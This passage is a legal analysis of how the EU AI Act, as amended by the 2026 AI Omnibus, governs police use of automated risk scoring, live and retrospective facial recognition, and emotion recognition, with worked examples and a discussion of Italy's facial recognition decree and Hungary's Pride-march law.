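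An opinion published by the research programme AlgoSoc argues that this right may have limited practical effect because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains a similar one. This matters less for Adam, since the GDPR does not cover police investigations. The police directive's right of access does not expressly include the logic of automated decisions, so Article 86 could add more to a person's rights against the police than against a bank.

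The criminal court can do the most for Adam. If he is in custody, the authorities must give his lawyer the documents essential to challenging his detention, and they must give the defence access to the material evidence before trial. The prosecution may argue that the score is neither an essential document nor material evidence, because the charge depends on the pills. The lawyer can ask whether any automated system contributed to the stop, and the judge can order an answer if national procedure allows it. If the search was unlawful, the court might exclude the pills, depending on national law.

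Making the register public would help Adam's lawyer know what to ask, but it would not show that the police had scored Adam. Officers would have to record in the case file that an AI system contributed to the stop. This is close to what Fair Trials asked for in 2021, and the rest of the register could stay secret. Journalists and researchers need a public register more, because they look for patterns across many cases and have no case file to consult.

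### Dates after the AI Omnibus

The example is set in 2028 because most duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), late technical standards and slow preparations in member states have made compliance harder than expected. Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

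The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the rules on classifying systems as high-risk, the technical requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers. These now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The text does not mention the registration rules, which are in a later part of the same chapter, or the right to an explanation. Formally, both have applied since 2 August 2026. They probably have no practical effect yet, because they concern high-risk systems and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk does not apply yet.

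If police start using a system before December 2027 and do not significantly change its design, both they and the provider have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The 2030 deadline is not new, but more systems now qualify for it because the starting date is later. If Adam's police force had bought its software in 2027, he might have had no right to an explanation under the Act in 2028, though data protection law and the rules on criminal evidence would still apply.

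AI components of the EU's large migration and security databases must comply with the AI Act by 31 December 2030 if they are in use before 2 August 2027. These databases include Eurodac, which stores asylum applicants' fingerprints, the Schengen Information System for police and border alerts, and ETIAS, the travel authorisation system for visitors who do not need a visa.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (June 2026), written with eight other groups including Amnesty International, Access Now and ECNL, objects to the delays. Fair Trials was not a named author. The paper warns that companies now have an incentive to sell systems before the deadline to avoid the full duties. For police systems this advantage is temporary because of the 2030 deadline, but people could be arrested or detained based on such a system before then.

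### Registration and access for rights bodies

The Commission had also wanted to abolish registration for systems that providers consider not to be high-risk. Parliament and the Council of the EU rejected this. EDRi and its partners welcomed the decision, arguing that without registration even the authorities might not know which providers had exempted themselves. But the AI Omnibus did remove the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available from these entries.

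Entries for police systems never included the reasons, so they lose only the list of countries. Article 49(4) still requires that list, but the annex point it cites no longer exists, which looks like a drafting error. The missing list could matter if a supervisor cannot tell whether a system exempted by its provider is available in the supervisor's country.

Article 77 originally let equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights request any documentation that the Act requires. Under the AI Omnibus, they must now go through the market surveillance authority, which has to grant access and, where necessary, get the documents from the provider or the police without undue delay. EDRi and its partners expect this to slow oversight, particularly of police and migration systems, though they acknowledge that rights bodies keep any direct powers they have under other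 laws.

One advantage of the new procedure for police systems is that the market surveillance authority can look up a system in the secure section and request its documents. A rights body cannot open that section, so it may not know which documents to ask for. How well this works will depend largely on whether the authority has enough staff and is willing to press the police for answers.

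## Whether the exceptions for facial recognition by police are narrow

The exceptions for live facial recognition are narrow in the purposes they allow, but they do little to limit how many people the cameras scan. The rules for recorded footage are much looser. They set no minimum for how serious a crime must be, and they do not apply until December 2027.

### The ban on live identification

Article 5(1)(h) bans real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. "Real-time" includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by briefly delaying the footage. Publicly accessible spaces include privately owned ones such as shops and stadiums, even if visitors need a ticket. The ban also binds anyone acting on behalf of the police, but a shop that scans customers for its own purposes falls under the GDPR instead. Companies can still sell these systems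 because the ban only covers their use, according to *Prohibited practices*, a summary of the Commission's non-binding February 2025 guidelines by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

Three exceptions let police use facial recognition. The first covers searches for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second covers preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third covers searches for a person suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years for it.

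Some of this wording is loose. A threat to life must be imminent, but a terrorist attack only has to be foreseeable, and a government on constant alert could claim that most of the time. Annex II covers drug trafficking and environmental crime as well as murder and terrorism. The four-year test is based on the maximum sentence for the offence, not the sentence the suspect is likely to get, so it does not by itself exclude a small-time drug dealer.

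Still, police cannot use facial recognition to watch for everyone they want to arrest. For example, the regulator says they are banned from installing mobile cameras with facial recognition in a shopping mall to identify wanted people.

### The conditions for live use

A country must first pass a law that allows live identification and specifies the purposes and offences it covers. The country can allow less than the AI Act does, or nothing. If it has no such law, the ban applies there without exceptions. The government must send its rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them.

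Police must then assess the impact on fundamental rights and register the system in the non-public part of the EU database. Article 27, which describes the assessment, does not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear exactly what police must produce before then.

Each use also needs permission from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The police must present objective evidence or clear indications that the search is necessary and proportionate. The authority must weigh the harm that could follow without the search against its consequences for everyone affected, and limit the search to the people, place and time strictly necessary. In an urgent case, police can start immediately and request permission within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete all the data and results.

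The police must notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use, leaving out sensitive operational data. Both authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes a report based on the combined figures. The national reports must include the number of decisions on requests for permission and their results, which would help to show whether courts ever refuse.

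These conditions limit whom the police look for, but the system still has to scan everyone who walks past. According to the investigative outlet IrpiMedia, a company called Sind tested facial recognition on 22,000 fans at Rome's Olympic stadium in 2014 to identify five people. Even if a court limited a search like that to five people and one evening, the cameras would still scan the whole crowd.

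### Recorded footage

The AI Act treats post identification as high-risk. Under Article 26(10), police who use it to search for someone suspected or convicted of a crime must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. An administrative authority can give it if the decision is binding and a court can review it, but the article does not require this authority to be independent. The article also does not limit searches to listed offences or to crimes that carry a minimum sentence.

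Police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exception seems to cover the most obvious use of the technology, in which officers compare a picture of an unknown offender with their database.

Even then, each use must be strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence. Police may not use these systems in an untargeted way, without any link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence or a missing person. They must also record each use in the police file, which could help the defendants Fair Trials worries about. However, the article gives only supervisory authorities a right to see these records, so a defence lawyer's access depends on other laws.

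The rule against untargeted use is a duty on deployers of high-risk systems, not one of the Act's bans, so Fair Trials was wrong in December 2023 to call retrospective facial recognition partly banned. The mistake is understandable because early accounts of the deal described a stricter rule. EDRi wrote at the time that police could use retrospective recognition only to search for suspects of serious crime, though nobody had yet defined "serious". The final article does not include that limit. Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'* reports that Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member of the European Parliament, complained that the text had changed after the deal to let police use the technology without court approval.

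### A robber and a shoplifter

Suppose a man robs a jeweller at gunpoint and escapes. The shop's camera has recorded his face, and the police get a name by comparing it with their photographs of people they have arrested. Once Article 26(10) applies, they can do this without authorisation because they are identifying a suspect for the first time.

The police now want to catch him at the central station. Armed robbery is in Annex II, and its maximum sentence is very likely to be at least four years. If national law allows live identification for this offence, a judge could let the police look for him at the station for three days. If a witness calls to say he is about to board a train, they could switch on the system first and ask the judge afterwards. A match would justify sending an officer to check who he is, but the police could not arrest him on the match alone. In a country without a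 law on live identification, they could not run the search.

The police might also search last week's station recordings to find out where he has been. They would need authorisation for this within 48 hours, because he is now a known suspect.

A woman then steals two bottles of perfume from a department store. No EU country can allow its police to search for her with live facial recognition for this theft, because shoplifting is not in Annex II and national law cannot add to it. But the police can compare the store's recording with their database without asking anyone's permission, as they did with the robber.

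Suppose police use facial recognition to identify a woman suspected of stealing two bottles of perfume. If they find her name and want to check a month of recordings for other thefts, they need authorisation. The authority should probably refuse if nobody has reported other thefts, because each use must concern a specific offence. Police data protection law might also stop the first search. It allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary, and a judge may doubt that a search over two bottles of perfume meets that standard.

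### Whether the Act legitimises facial recognition

Fair Trials' allies made most of the detailed arguments for a full ban. Amnesty International's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), a coalition letter from the last day of negotiations, noted that the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and the EU's data protection supervisors backed the bans Parliament wanted. In a letter of 29 November, published by Amnesty International (2023), campaigners warned that partial bans were "likely to legitimise rather than limit" abusive surveillance.

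In a 2024 analysis published by AlgorithmWatch, the coalition argued that every use of live facial recognition in public spaces violates everyone's rights, and that the AI Act makes it possible to legalise some uses for the first time in the EU. A further, practical argument for a complete ban is that once a city has bought cameras to find kidnapped children, using them for something else takes only a change in the law or an officer willing to ignore it.

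The charge misreads the AI Act, which does not itself give any police force permission to use live recognition. The Act prevents governments from allowing more than the three exceptions, and they can still ban the technology completely. *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, a press release by Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against such surveillance, makes the more precise objection that the Act sets conditions for using these systems.

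The political version of the charge is harder to dismiss, because a minister who wants live facial recognition can now present it as implementing a European law that already lists the permitted purposes. It is hard to prove that the Act makes governments more likely to introduce the technology, but there is some evidence from Italy.

The coalition also claimed that suspicion of any crime would be enough to justify searching recorded footage, and that this was a lower threshold than under data protection law. It was right that Article 26(10) does not require the crime to be serious. The article is even broader than the coalition said in one respect, because a search can be linked to a foreseeable threat of an offence instead of a suspected offence. But suspicion alone is not enough, because the search must also be strictly necessary. The article also does not lower the threshold in data protection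 law, because it expressly leaves the police directive's rules on biometric data in place.

### Italy's decree

Italy's data protection authority declared a police system called SARI Real Time unlawful in 2021, three years before the AI Act. The system would have compared the faces of passers-by with a list of up to 10,000 people, and the authority feared indiscriminate mass surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority*. In June 2026, police were still using SARI only in non-real-time mode, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas* (2026).

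That summer the government prepared a decree to bring Italian law into line with the AI Act. The draft allowed live identification, but the bigger dispute was over recorded footage. It would have let police collect the biometric data of people passing through squares, stadiums and public events and keep it for seven days in case someone committed a crime. According to Magenta (2026) in *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*, the government argued that collecting the data and recognising people were separate stages. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act, said the decree risked allowing mass collection of biometric data. A Commission spokesperson warned that the Act did not allow AI to monitor people's daily movements in public.

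The government's argument may hold against the ban on live identification, since the police would have identified people later. It is weaker against Article 5(1)(e), which bans building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of CCTV footage. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the guidelines apply that ban to temporary databases and to footage from streets and parks. It is debatable, though, whether police are "scraping" when they process images from their own cameras.

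Ministers approved a narrower version on 4 August. According to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026), police can keep the footage for seven days, but can run facial recognition on it only after a crime and only to confirm the identity of someone they already suspect. This is stricter than the AI Act, which would let police search for an unknown shoplifter. The interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, said there was "no generalised Big Brother", Il Sole 24 Ore reported.

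The decree lets senior police officers ask a public prosecutor for permission to run live searches to prevent specific threats or to find missing people and certain victims. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* reports that permission lasts up to 15 days, with an extension of up to 15 more, and must specify the area and the people sought. The AI Act requires permission to come from a judicial authority or an independent administrative one. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, so they probably satisfy the wording, but a prosecutor who is also running the investigation is a weaker check than a judge.

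The Italian decree's clause on deleting data is more doubtful. If police run a live search without valid permission, they must delete the data, except for data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". The data protection authority had asked the government to define this exception, but the approved text refers only to Italy's general law on police data. The exception does little harm if it covers only ordinary video that the police could have kept anyway. But if it covers matches or facial data from the unauthorised search, it contradicts the AI Act, which requires police to delete everything.

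The decree was not yet in force in early September. On 1 October, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reported that Italy had started using the technology and that the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights was monitoring concerns about privacy and surveillance.

Italy's experience therefore provides evidence for both sides. Its government used the AI Act to introduce a practice that the national regulator had blocked, as the coalition had feared. But after the Commission objected, the government gave up its plan to collect biometric data from crowds in advance, although disagreements among the governing parties also played a part. Data protection law also provided a check. In 2025 the interior ministry suspended a face-matching system at Rome's Olympic stadium after the data protection authority challenged it, about two months after Piantedosi assured the Senate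 that it complied with privacy rules.

### Hungary and Germany

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended them anyway, a petty offence punishable by a fine. Rights groups argued that this breached the AI Act. Whether they were right depends largely on how quickly the police match the faces.

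If officers use facial recognition to identify people at a forbidden march while it is under way, they break the ban, because attending such a march is not an offence listed in Annex II. If they photograph the crowd and run the search a week later, they are carrying out post identification, which Article 5 does not ban. A search within the hour is harder to classify because the Act does not specify how long a "significant delay" is.

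The limits in Article 26(10) may not help the marchers much even after they start to apply. A court would have to decide whether a petty offence is a "criminal offence" under the Act. If it is not, the police would lack the link to a crime that the article normally requires. If it is, they could try to use the exception for first identifying a suspect to search for thousands of marchers without authorisation. They would still have to show that each search was strictly necessary, and the marchers could rely on data protection law and their right to peaceful assembly.

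A German parliamentary committee approved a bill in July 2026 that would give the federal police new powers, including AI-based real-time surveillance, according to The Munich Eye's *German Federal Police Granted Expanded Surveillance Powers with New Legislation*. This may not include live facial recognition, since software can also flag behaviour as suspicious without identifying anyone.

### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

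The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions from people's faces, voices or other biometric data only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A police force generally cannot use such a system on its own officers at work, but it can use one on the suspects it questions. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that the ban is meant to address the imbalance of power between employers and workers and between schools and students, but a suspect in an interview room has even less power than a worker or student. The scientific doubts in the Act's preamble, such as that people express emotions differently across cultures, also apply to police interviews.

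The coalition was right about this gap but wrong to say that the ban on biometric categorisation is also limited to workplaces and education. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to infer sensitive facts such as race, religion, politics or sexual orientation in any setting. However, it makes an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read broadly, those last words could exempt the police from the ban altogether. The German regulator's summary describes only the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired datasets, including by police. On that reading, officers could sort photographs they already hold, but could not use cameras to guess the religion of people walking past.
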